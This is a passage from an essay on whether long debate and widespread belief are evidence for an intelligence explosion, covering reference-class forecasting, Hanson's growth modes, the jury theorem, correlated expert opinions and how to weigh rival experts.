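Smalley was therefore wrong if he meant that no such reaction could be reliable. He also predicted that the list of reliable ones would be very short, and so far it is. Multiplying the four success rates for the eight-atom pattern gives about 70%, and a hundred steps at 97% each would all succeed only one time in twenty. After forty years, nobody has built an assembler, and making large products would require far lower error rates or a way to correct mistakes. Both papers come from one company, CBN Nano Technologies, and Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who have promoted the idea for decades, helped write them.

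Nobody doubts that fusion releases energy, since it powers stars and hydrogen bombs, but physicists, engineers and energy economists have argued since the 1950s about whether a fusion power station could work and pay for itself. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference in Geneva, predicted that a method for controlled fusion would be found within two decades. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, though the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. As of 2026, no commercial fusion power station exists.

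Parapsychology is the oldest of the five disputes. Scholars in London founded the Society for Psychical Research in 1882 to investigate telepathy and similar claims, and psychologists, physicists, statisticians and stage magicians have argued over the results ever since. The experiments are cheap to run. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem reported that people correctly guessed which of two curtains on a screen would hide an erotic picture 53% of the time, even though a computer chose the curtain after each guess. Zoltan Kekecs and colleagues agreed a design with believers and sceptics, repeated the experiment and published the results in 2023. People were right in 49.9% of almost 38,000 guesses. Most scientists had rejected the field long before that, but some researchers still work in it.

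| Idea | Debated from | Wait for a decisive test | From test to broad agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continental drift | 1912 | 51 years | about 5 years |
| Nuclear chain reaction | 1933 | 5 years | about 4 years |
| Parapsychology | 1882 | no test that both sides accept as final | none after 144 years |
| Fusion power | 1950s | over 70 years so far | not reached |
| Molecular assemblers | 1986 | 40 years so far | not reached |

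### Why some disputes ended

The disputes over drift and the chain reaction ended when someone could make a measurement that would show whether the idea was right. The quality of the debaters does not explain the different outcomes, since Rutherford knew more about the nucleus than anyone alive and Smalley was a fine chemist. In his open letter, Drexler compared his own studies to the calculations on chain reactions that preceded the Manhattan Project. But physicists had counted the neutrons from uranium by the spring of 1939, three years before that project began, and Drexler had no equivalent measurement.

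One working machine is enough to prove a claim that people will one day build something, but a failed machine refutes only its own design. Szilard's five years of failure ruled out particular elements but not his general idea. Seventy years of fusion reactors have likewise ruled out only particular designs, and a self-improving AI that stalled would do the same. Unless critics find a conflict with known physics, a false claim of this kind can stay open indefinitely.

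Parapsychology shows that even cheap experiments may not be enough to expose a false claim. If its central claim is false, as most scientists think, and a claim counts as exposed only when no informed defenders are left, this one has lasted 144 years. Under the survival formula, the chance of that is less than one in a million at a refutation rate of 0.1 per year and 24% at a rate of 0.01, so the lower rate fits far better. If rejection by most scientists is enough, the claim was exposed long ago, but so was continental drift, which most geologists had rejected by 1940. The argument from long discussion needs a single standard of exposure, and either one weakens it, because false ideas can survive the strict standard for a century and the loose standard rejects true ideas as well as false ones.

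For an undated singularity claim, the rate is probably 0.01 or less, so twenty years of survival should barely change anyone's opinion. The rate should be higher for versions that give a date or a quantity. Anyone will be able to check Vinge's outer limit of 2030 once that year is over. Economists can also measure how fast the returns to AI research diminish, which is the closest equivalent, for the intelligence explosion, to Szilard's measurement of neutrons.

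### Why the five cases give no base rate

Five ideas are too few to give a reliable estimate of how often long-debated ideas come true. Two of these five did, or 40%, but even if someone had picked the five at random, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 5% to 85%.

These cases are also not a random sample. People remember drift and the bomb because they turned out to be important, while most failed ideas from the same period have been forgotten. Suppose informed people once debated a hundred ideas, of which ten were true. If we remember all ten true ideas but only nine of the false ones, our list will show a success rate of 53% instead of 10%. A list of long disputes also leaves out false ideas that critics refuted within a year, which makes refutation look slower than it usually is. The cases help show how disputes end, but the low rate suggested for singularity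 claims is based on their resemblance to fusion and assemblers, not on an average of all five cases.

### A new world that never came

A larger and less hand-picked set of cases might be a better guide. Psychologists distinguish the *inside view*, a prediction from the details of a case, from the *outside view*, a prediction from how similar cases turned out. The outside view can be very accurate. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When the researchers asked when they usually finished, the students said one day before.

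In the winter of 2009–10, a LessWrong member called taw applied this method to the singularity in *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*. Taw grouped belief in the singularity with other beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and said that this class was huge and had a success rate of 0%. In taw's view, believers could accept a very low probability, find a better class or explain why the outside view failed here.

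Yudkowsky replied that taw's scepticism belonged to the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, which had also never been correct. He called trading classes like this "reference class tennis". Other readers pointed out that changing the class slightly could reverse the answer, and that taw's method would have ruled out every new technology, because before the first success the record of attempts is either empty or a list of failures. Taw allowed that the outside view might work badly in some situations, but asked how anyone could recognise them.

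The 0% figure is also too low, even if every past prophecy has failed. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, gives 1/(n + 2) after n failures. Ninety-eight failed prophecies would therefore leave a 1% chance for the next one. The record is even weaker evidence against prophecies of human extinction because, as one reader noted, nobody would be around to count a success.

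The comparison is stronger when it concerns the believers. Another reader argued that people have a strong need to believe in life after death and godlike beings, and that they treat "not impossible" as if it meant "highly likely". Religious expectations of a new world have survived centuries of discussion by learned people. They are weak evidence about whether machines can improve themselves, but they show that a false belief that meets such a need can easily last for decades. A belief's survival is therefore weaker evidence that it is true, because the likelihood ratio is closer to 1.

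### Jumps in economic growth

Hanson preferred a class with numbers in it. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to 54 estimates of world economic output over two million years. He treated history as a few periods of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the last. To join two periods with outputs x and y, he used the formula

combined output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

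When a is 1, this is the sum, and as a gets larger, the switch to the faster period becomes more sudden. In the model he favoured, output doubled every 224,000 years while people hunted and every 909 years after they took up farming. It would double every 6.3 years once industrial growth fully took over. If the next jump is like the earlier ones, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks after it.

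That prediction depends heavily on the choice of curve. Hanson also tried a plain sum of four exponentials, which fitted the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%, and gave a next doubling time of anywhere from under three weeks to four years. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, he later predicted a doubling time of a week to a month, but dividing today's doubling time of 15 years by the 60- to 250-fold jumps he cites there gives three weeks to three months. The date of the next jump is just as uncertain. Counting doublings from the hunting and farming periods suggests that it is already overdue, while counting them from the growth of animal brains suggests about 2075.

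Brian Holtz objected in *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies* that the pattern rests on two transitions in human history. Ege Erdil replied that nobody can assume the present growth rate will continue forever either, so a forecaster needs some model. That is a reasonable defence of making the estimate, but not of putting much weight on it. Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth* points out that the record could reflect continuous acceleration instead of separate modes. Hanson had tested one such curve and found that it fit much worse, with an average error of 10%, though the curve had fewer adjustable parameters.

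Hanson's class also supports a different singularity from Good's. He expects the jump to come from machines that can do most human mental work, because labour is the scarcest input in the economy. He says his forecast does not depend on how fast the machines' intelligence increases.

### Ordinary inventions and the limits of analogy

New technologies appear all the time, including some that experts had called impossible, and several readers of taw's post thought AI belonged with these. One put it in the class of shocking things that science was never supposed to do, such as building flying machines. Another replied with the examples of flying cars and houses on the moon, and observed that new capabilities tend to arrive more often than the uses people expect of them. A reader called Larks added that flight had not raised the trend in economic growth and that nuclear weapons had not changed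 international relations much, though others disputed this. Hanson agrees about economic growth, and says that most innovations do not change its basic rate. The record of ordinary inventions is therefore much stronger evidence for the arrival of human-level AI than for a transformed world afterwards.

Yudkowsky thought that all these comparisons stretched the method too far. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* he compared the student essays to drawing another ball from a barrel after many similar draws. The new case resembles the past ones as closely as they resemble each other, so it makes sense to predict from them and stop there. He thought farming and self-improving AI were not alike in this way. If he had to choose a comparison, he would class such an AI with the origin of life and the arrival of human design. He argued that, whatever happened, people could pick a matching class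 afterwards, and that if nothing happened they would say it had been like the apocalypse predicted in the Book of Daniel.

Yudkowsky preferred to reason from causes, even if the answers were vague. In *The Weak Inside View* (2008), he argued that human engineers had produced Moore's law, so nobody should extend its curve past the point where much faster minds take over their work. He predicted that progress would speed up, but not by how much. One reader replied that computers already helped to design chips, yet the doubling time had not shortened because each generation posed harder problems. Yudkowsky also asked how surprised Hanson would be if his series of growth modes did not continue. Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half, which is modest confidence for someone often seen as the main advocate of the outside view.

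Hanson objected that he had never tried to end the argument. He said that outside and inside views differ in degree, with outside views relying more on surface features of known value and inside views more on deeper concepts and longer chains of inference. He therefore thought that anyone who reasons from "intelligence" and "self-improving" should check how well such concepts have worked before. Yudkowsky was willing to discuss that but maintained that people search for a reference class that supports what they already believe and then present the result as neutral.

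Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about much of this before. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) proposed counting how often predictions of unprecedented events came true. Yudkowsky answered that choosing a reference class after seeing the question biases the result. Hanson replied that even a crude outside view usually beats intuition. Both points are sound, and the remedy for the bias is to set the rules for inclusion before looking at the outcomes, as in a good collection of scored forecasts.

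*Model Combination and Adjustment* proposes using several models and reference classes together instead of defending one. This is easier for the singularity than the dispute over reference classes suggests, because the classes bear on different parts of the claim. Ordinary inventions are relevant to whether anyone will build human-level AI, and Hanson's growth modes are relevant to whether the economy would then accelerate. None of the classes includes a machine that redesigned itself, so the claim that human-level AI would lead to an intelligence explosion has to be judged by direct argument and experiment.

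## Why many opinions may count as few

The argument from long discussion relies on how many people have taken part as well as how long it has lasted. One thoughtful person who takes the singularity seriously may be eccentric, but thousands have done so, and it seems unlikely that they are all mistaken. How unlikely depends on how they came to agree. They would all have had to go wrong in the same direction if they worked the question out separately, but one mistake could account for all of them if they took their view from each other or from the same few books.

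### The jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet published the classic argument for trusting the majority of a large group. Suppose a jury has to choose between two answers, one of which is correct. Each juror is right with the same probability, which is greater than one half, and independently of the others. As the jury grows, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 100%. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time with three jurors, 75% with 11 and 98% with 101.

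The condition that jurors err independently almost never holds. A secret ballot doesn't guarantee it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, because jurors who never speak to each other may still have heard the same lying witness. Shared evidence, concepts and methods all make votes correlated. If one juror is right, the evidence was probably good, so the others are probably right too.

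Suppose the jurors share evidence that points to the right answer in 70% of cases. Each juror is right 70% of the time in those cases and 30% of the time in the others, or 58% overall. If jurors with that average erred independently, the majority in a jury of 101 would be right about 95% of the time. Because they share the evidence, the majority is right 67% of the time with 11 jurors and 70% with 101. Larger juries do no better, because a very large jury almost always follows the evidence and is therefore wrong whenever the evidence is misleading. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a general theorem of this kind, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups.

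For most of the debate about the singularity, everyone had much the same evidence: Moore's law, the history of AI, the example of the human brain and a handful of arguments. If these misled one careful reader, they probably misled many others. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a larger crowd is more likely to be right only if its members do better than chance, and nobody has shown that they do on questions like this. If they do worse, a larger crowd is more likely to be wrong.

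### Copied answers

Horgan compared belief in the singularity with religious faith, and philosophers have long debated whether the number of believers is evidence for a religion. In *Consensus Gentium*, Thomas Kelly (2011) examined the argument that God probably exists because most people think so. He thinks widespread agreement can be evidence, but only if the truth of the belief is part of the best explanation of why people hold it.

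In his main example, ten people attempt a difficult calculation and all get 138. The best explanation is that 138 is correct, since it would be a remarkable coincidence for them all to make the same mistake. Now suppose that only one of them did the calculation and the others copied his answer, directly or indirectly. The copying completely explains the agreement, whether or not 138 is correct, so the ten answers provide exactly as much evidence as one.

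In public debate, too, people can count the same opinion twice. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement warning that AI could cause human extinction, signed by, among others, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped to create modern AI. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told reporters that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat and that the world had to take them seriously. Fisher and Severini (2025) object in *Making AI Inevitable* that he made a deeply divided field sound unanimous. He was also repeating the experts' opinion, so anyone who had already counted theirs should not have counted his as a separate one.

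People's opinions can overlap even when nobody copies anyone else. Kelly credits the philosopher Hartry Field with the point that if two people are bound to react to the same evidence in the same way, their agreement is one piece of evidence, not two. Fisher and Severini describe a singularity prediction from long before Vinge. The historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal production to a general law of acceleration, and in 1909 he predicted that technological progress would become almost vertical by 2025 at the latest. Adams certainly didn't get the idea from Vinge or Kurzweil, but both he and Kurzweil reached it by extending an exponential curve. If that method is unsound, they made the same mistake.

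Kelly thinks the lack of independence is the best objection to the argument from common belief, but he offers a partial defence. People who pick up a belief from others can drop it later, so if many of them think about it and keep it, their persistence needs an explanation. Everyone learns from a teacher that 2 + 2 = 4, and it still seems true whenever they check. This is probably the best defence of the argument from long discussion too, since proponents have had decades to change their minds. Its strength depends on whether they kept checking. Kelly compares an uncritical believer to a schoolboy who copies an answer early in an exam and hands it in unchanged at the end. Garfinkel found that people were building careers on arguments hardly anyone had examined closely, which suggests that some proponents kept their belief without checking it.

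### The effective number of opinions

Most real cases fall between ten separate calculations and one calculation copied nine times. A formula shows how much weight a partly independent group should carry.

Suppose n people each estimate when human-level AI will arrive. Let σ² be the variance of each person's error, which measures how widely such estimates miss. Let ρ be the average correlation between two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The error in the group's average estimate then has a variance of

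(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For m fully independent people, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of opinions, the number of independent people who would be as informative as the group:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

As the number of people n grows, the effective number m approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. With 1,000 people and a correlation ρ of 0.3, m is 1,000/300.7, or about 3.3. The first ten people count as about 2.7 independent people, so the other 990 add only about 0.6.

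| Correlation ρ | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The result comes from Clemen and Winkler (1985), who called such upper limits "remarkably low" in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. In *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) described the value of one more correlated expert as "usually very little".

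Even moderate copying produces a correlation of this size. Suppose each person copies the opinion of the same leader with probability c, and otherwise forms an independent one. Two followers share the leader's error only when both copy, so the correlation ρ between their opinions is c². If c is 0.55, ρ is about 0.3, and the opinions of a thousand people who think for themselves almost half the time count as only three or four independent opinions.

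No one has measured ρ well for opinions about the singularity, but researchers have measured how closely experts agree in other fields. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) describes an experiment in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many advertising pages it would sell each year. They had the same five pieces of information, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. These figures cannot be used directly in the formula, because they are correlations between forecasts, not errors, and good forecasters agree partly because they are right. But they show how alike experts' opinions become when the experts share information and training.

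Correlation between opinions greatly reduces their combined likelihood ratio. Suppose each opinion in favour of an intelligence explosion, taken alone, is 1.5 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Ten independent opinions would have a combined ratio of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and would raise a prior of 5% to 75%. A thousand opinions with a correlation (ρ) of 0.3 would count as about 3.3 independent ones. Their combined ratio would be only about 1.5 to the power of 3.3, or 3.8, and would raise the same prior to 17%.

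A few outsiders can therefore add more information than many more insiders. If ρ is 0.5 within a community, a thousand of its members provide about as much information as two independent people. Fifty members of a second community, with the same correlation among themselves but none with the first, provide almost as much. Adding those fifty nearly doubles the total, whereas adding another thousand insiders would barely change it. Kelly gives an example from the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?* A stuck contestant could phone the friend most likely to know the answer or poll the studio audience. The friends were right about 65% of the time and the audience 91%, because many ordinary people had answered without conferring.

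### Who joins the discussion

People also choose whether to take part in the discussion, which skews the opinions a reader comes across. Suppose 1,000 able people hear about the intelligence explosion, and the 100 who find it promising go on to study it and write about it. Of the other 900, ten publish an objection and the rest return to their own work. A reader who surveys the literature will find that 91% of authors (100 of 110) support the idea, even though 90% of the people who heard about it did not find it promising.

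If the idea had been better and 200 people had found it promising, the same habits would have produced 200 supporters and about nine critics, or 96% support. Twice as many people would have been convinced, but the literature would look almost the same. Readers can't learn anything from the number of supporters without knowing how many people considered the idea and dropped it, and nobody keeps a record of them. Adding more authors doesn't help, because they were all selected in the same way.

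In every speculative field, skeptics speak up less often than believers. Physicists who think fusion power is a long way off seldom give talks about it, so the public mostly hears from those who think it is close. The effect is probably stronger for the singularity, since someone who thinks the subject is silly has little to gain professionally by writing about it.

Self-selection can also affect figures that look neutral. Fisher and Severini point out that Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, set aside the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on surveys of experts instead. About 68% of the respondents to those surveys came from conferences that the surveys' creators had run, and people who thought the question meaningless were less likely to reply. Fisher and Severini suspect that many who did reply had already absorbed ideas from the singularity movement. If so, Vinge's and Kurzweil's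 ideas still influenced the figures Bostrom used, and now carried the authority of a survey.

### Common sources

Fisher and Severini trace later forecasts back to Vinge and Kurzweil. By their account, Vinge's 1993 essay set the pattern with three mechanisms: accelerating progress, an intelligence explosion, and competition so fierce that nobody will hold back. Kurzweil added that each technology levels off but one that improves faster replaces it, so progress as a whole stays exponential. Sam Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* extends the exponential curve to the whole economy. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, distances himself from the singularity movement in *The Coming Wave* (2023), but Fisher and Severini find the same assumptions in his book. It assumes that computer hardware has grown exponentially, that technology in general does the same, and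 that the growth will continue until people can hardly control it.

Fisher and Severini infer influence mainly from resemblance rather than measuring it, and two people can notice that computers keep getting faster without having read the same essay. Sharing a source also does not make a view wrong. Every physicist learned mechanics from Newton's successors, but physicists can check Newton's laws in a laboratory, and until recently nobody could do anything similar for Vinge's mechanisms. A forecaster who has since looked at how AI systems are improving has added to the ideas he inherited, so his opinion should count for more than one that only repeats them.

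The people who worry most about advanced AI also belong to a fairly close community. *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* describes them as an epistemic community, roughly a group with its own ways of producing and judging knowledge. It identifies four channels through which they develop and spread their ideas: careers advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Someone can discover the subject on a forum, get advice there about a career in it, and then write papers or enter competitions that colleagues from the same forum will judge. All of these steps raise ρ, even though each may be reasonable.

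According to an announcement from Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, members of this community have also spread across technology companies, universities and policy organisations. As a result, agreement can look more independent than it is. If a company, a professor and a think tank all give the same warning, the people behind it may have learned the argument on the same forum and know each other well.

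Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured part of this separation. They compared AI safety, which includes work on the risks of very advanced systems, with AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as biased decisions, by mapping who had written with whom across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two papers, 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. Only 5% of papers supplied more than 85% of the links between the two fields. Removing the 400 best-connected authors from the analysis raised the share of collaborations within a field to 91%.

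Most of these papers have nothing to do with the singularity, and people who never write together may still read each other's work. Even so, the figures suggest that safety researchers mostly discuss their work with each other. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, in the online publication Transformer, argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world and, in leaving academia, may have lost some of its strengths. One of those strengths is having to convince people who do not already share your assumptions.

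Money also makes opinions more alike. Kelly remarks that nobody thinks the case for Islam would be stronger if birth rates in Muslim countries had been twice as high. Similarly, if a foundation doubled its grants for research on advanced AI, there would soon be more researchers who thought the subject important, but their number would reflect the grants rather than the subject's importance. Their findings might well be evidence, to be judged on its merits.

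### An idea that appeals to careful people

In his talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, Cegłowski tries to explain why so many clever people share the worry about superintelligence. He asks his audience to imagine visitors in robes and beads who announce that a UFO is coming. Even if you couldn't answer their arguments, you would recognise a cult and turn them away. He thinks the worry about superintelligence deserves similar suspicion, because it offers an apocalypse, a possible escape from death and a leading role for computer programmers. He also compares it to string theory, which is fun to think about but which experiments can't test. On this view, intelligence doesn't protect people from the idea, because those most at risk enjoy following a long chain of abstract reasoning to a startling conclusion.

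One reader who had accepted the idea after studying it and the criticism of it granted much of this. He thought it was reasonable to count the idea's resemblance to cults as evidence against it. But he said it had won over thoughtful people who were trying to find the truth and were willing to give up mistaken beliefs, which cults do not usually do. He thought a person could reasonably start out either for or against the idea, depending on how much weight they gave to its impressive supporters.

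The reply is correct in principle, and a likelihood ratio shows what the two men disagree about. Suppose the idea, if true, would have a 90% chance of attracting careful people. Someone who thinks that only 30% of false ideas of this kind would attract them gets a ratio of 3, which is useful evidence. Cegłowski thinks this particular kind of false idea is very good at attracting them. If he put the chance at 80%, his ratio would be only 1.1. Parapsychology gives his view some support, since distinguished scholars founded and staffed its first society. Field's observation also applies here. If careful people share a weakness for a certain style of argument, a hundred of them falling for it should not count as a hundred independent judgments.

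But Cegłowski's explanation creates a problem for sceptics. Kelly notes that if copying were enough to explain religious belief, Freud would not have needed to explain it by wishful thinking. By the same reasoning, a sceptic who says that people believe in the singularity because they long for immortality has accepted that copying alone does not explain the belief. Something about the idea keeps persuading people, and one possible reason is that it is true.

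### Sceptics are correlated too

The formula applies to the sceptics as well, so none of this is a reason to believe them instead. In 2007 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel observed that the vast majority of AI researchers were deeply sceptical of the kind of optimism in Kurzweil's book. Fisher and Severini quote him and add that academics have often refused to discuss the subject at all. A professor who dismisses the singularity because his colleagues do has copied his answer, just like a student who took his from Kurzweil.

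Many of those researchers also had the same reason for their doubts. AI researchers had promised far too much in the 1960s and again in the 1980s, and the field lost funding and respect when they failed to deliver. That was a sensible reason for caution, but a thousand people who drew the same lesson from those two failures count as fewer than a thousand independent judges. Researchers also sort themselves by opinion. One who finds the singularity plausible may leave a university for a company or institute that works on it, which makes the department more sceptical on average even if nobody there has changed their mind.

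Fisher and Severini think sceptics are more varied and mostly arrived at their views separately. The philosopher John Searle doubts that a machine could have a mind, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects modest gains in productivity, and the forecaster Theodore Modis thinks growth always levels off. Such different reasons should mean a lower ρ, so a dozen sceptics may well count for more than a dozen proponents who learned the argument from Bostrom. But the sceptics also agree less than they seem to, because even if Searle is right about minds, a mindless machine could still transform the world.

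The two sides are not always independent. Modis's research supplied much of the data for Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. They disagree about whether the data follow an exponential curve or the middle of an S-curve, which starts slowly, rises steeply and then flattens. Modis favours S-curves just as Kurzweil favours exponentials. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%, but use in the United States has since passed 90%.

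### People who changed their minds

An opinion is stronger evidence when its holder had reasons to think otherwise. Suppose the head of an AI company would call human-level AI imminent 90% of the time if it were, and 80% of the time if it were not, because investors like to hear it. His statement has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. A lifelong sceptic might say the same only 30% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false. Her statement would have a ratio of 6, so it would outweigh many statements like his.

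Hinton is the best-known case. He had spent his career building neural networks and thought machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further. In 2023 he said he no longer believed this, and he left Google because of his fears about AI. He gained little by doing so, since he gave up a senior position and cast doubt on his life's work. That makes his opinion better evidence about how soon such machines might arrive than about how dangerous they would be. Fisher and Severini report that he attributes the split between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed".

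Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had even less reason to welcome the conclusion. He had long argued that human thought was far subtler than anything computers did, and he expected computers to take hundreds of years to come close to it. In a 2023 interview, he said that AI might soon eclipse humanity and that watching his core beliefs collapse was traumatic. Neither man took up the subject because the singularity appealed to him, so self-selection explains their views much less well than it explains a forum member's.

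Hinton's and Hofstadter's opinions are still not fully independent, because they changed their minds within a few years of each other and largely for the same reason, the unexpected ability of large language models. Anyone who has already taken that progress into account should avoid counting it again each time an eminent person is impressed by it. Hinton and Hofstadter do add their judgement of what the progress means, and they know far more about minds and neural networks than most people who share their conclusion.

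Converts also attract more attention when their new opinion is more alarming. Hinton's resignation made headlines around the world, but few people outside the field heard that Garfinkel, who worked at an institute devoted to such risks, had cut his estimate of one of them by a factor of ten. Like Hinton, he had changed his mind against the interests of his profession, so anyone who gives Hinton's opinion extra weight for that should do the same for Garfinkel's.

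## Whose judgement to follow when informed people disagree

Hinton and Garfinkel both know far more about AI than most people, and they changed their minds in opposite directions. Someone who can't spend years studying the subject has to decide how much to trust each of them, as well as the researchers, economists and company heads who disagree publicly about the singularity. Going by reputation is risky, because people can be famous for one kind of knowledge and know nothing special about this question.

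### What makes someone an expert

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, defined an expert as someone who holds many more true beliefs about a subject than most people and can use them to answer new questions about it. He also allowed a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the evidence and leading researchers' views of it, even if her own conclusions are wrong.

Nobody can yet show that they are an expert on the singularity in the stronger sense, because nobody knows which answers are true. Chalmers, Thorstad and Yudkowsky disagree, though all three are experts in the weaker sense of knowing the arguments very well.

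Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between rival experts:

1. the arguments they give, and how they answer each other's
2. how many other experts agree with each of them
3. what other experts think of their competence, including their degrees and posts
4. their interests and biases
5. their track records.

A layperson usually can't check the arguments directly, because they rest on facts that only specialists know, but she can still watch the debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Goldman warned against judging experts by their fluency, because people can learn it. Comparing how experts answer objections doesn't separate the two sides on the singularity, since each has kept answering the other.

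Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies did. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may choose to study their most promising drugs. Even so, a reader has good reason to trust a favourable result less when the manufacturer paid for it.

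Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence of which expert to trust. Non-experts can often check them, because many questions get easier to answer with time. Saying whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130 takes specialist knowledge today, but anyone there on the day will be able to look up and see. Predictions about the singularity will also become easy to check, though for the most distant ones that will be too late to help anyone choose an expert.

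### When expert judgement is reliable

The psychologist James Shanteau found that the quality of expert judgement depends mainly on the task. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, reproduce his list of ten features, which in plain words are:

| Experts tend to judge well when | Experts tend to judge badly when |
|---|---|
| the thing they judge stays the same | it keeps changing |
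| they judge objects | they judge behaviour |
| they agree about what they are looking at | they disagree about it |
| the problem is fairly predictable | it is less predictable |
| people expect some errors | people expect few errors |
| the task repeats | the task is unique |
| they get feedback | they get none |
| they can analyse the problem objectively | they have only subjective analysis |
| they can split the problem into parts | they cannot |
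| decision aids are common | decision aids are rare |

Armstrong and his co-authors applied the list to predictions of when human-level AI will arrive. The only clearly favourable feature they found was that everybody expects errors. The lack of feedback worried them most. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether she was right, but someone who predicts human-level AI in thirty years may wait that long to learn anything about her judgement.

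They also separated progress that needs only steady work, which managers can often schedule quite well, from progress that needs new ideas. As an example of the second kind, they asked how anyone could predict when mathematicians would settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than a century. If human-level AI needs ideas that nobody has had yet, experts can't reliably predict when it will arrive either.

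An individual expert can do better by changing the task. She can break the problem into parts, use an explicit model and make some predictions that will soon come due. The five groups whose opinions on the singularity people quote most often differ in how far their work lets them do this:

| Group | What they know best | Feedback they get | Interests that could bias them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | how current systems work and which methods have failed | fast on experiments, very slow on long-range dates | pay and shares from AI companies; grants and academic reputation |
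| Philosophers | whether the premises support the conclusion | very little | careers built on the subject; donors who care about it |
| Economists | how labour, capital and research affect growth | regular data, but almost no past cases of a jump in growth | usually small, though some work for or advise AI companies |
| Professional forecasters | how to turn mixed evidence into probabilities | fast on short-range questions, none yet on distant ones | fees and reputation, which often depend on accuracy |
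| Laboratory heads | their own unreleased systems and plans | fast on products, slow on predictions about society | the value of their company and its need for investors |

Laboratory heads have the strongest financial interests, and these can bias their claims in different directions. Predicting that powerful AI is near can attract investors and staff. Warning that it is dangerous can attract regulators, but it can also make a product sound impressive. This makes it hard to correct for the bias by a fixed amount. A laboratory head's report of what a new system can do is better evidence than a forecast for 2045, because outsiders can soon test the system and embarrass anyone who exaggerated.

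Credentials are a poor guide to which group will be right. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, judged its prospects much better than the scientists who founded the field in the 1950s, although Armstrong and his co-authors thought the founders should have been far more reliable. This one case shows how little expertise in building machines may help with predicting them, but it doesn't show that outsiders are generally right.

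None of the five groups is expert on the whole claim. Gregory Lewis, who works on catastrophic biological risks, gives a parallel in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). Astronomers and early rocket scientists agreed on the acceleration that space travel required. The astronomers thought this acceleration infeasible, but they had no special knowledge of whether anyone could build an engine to produce it. They were therefore the wrong people to ask, even though the question was about space.

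### Following the majority

In June 2010 the LessWrong member Yoreth used the majority's view as an argument against the singularity. Yoreth asked why, if such a momentous event was close and a small group of programmers could bring it about, the mainstream hardly mentioned it and governments weren't racing to build self-improving AI. Yoreth was inferring from the silence of outsiders, whereas the argument from long discussion relies on what insiders have failed to refute.

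Majorities often deserve trust. Lewis notes that when many people guess the number of sweets in a jar, the average is usually closer to the true number than almost any single guess. A person who sees all her neighbours' bins out on Tuesday should doubt her memory that the collection is on Thursday.

One explanation for the silence about the singularity is that in 2010 most people had never considered it. Yoreth's readers gave several others. The US government had already put a lot of money into AI and been disappointed. Governments had also not started a crash programme to release nuclear energy until they feared that Nazi Germany would do it first. One reader recalled that when Bertrand Russell warned the House of Lords in 1948 that nuclear weapons would spread, his fellow peers agreed but thought it was a problem for their grandchildren.

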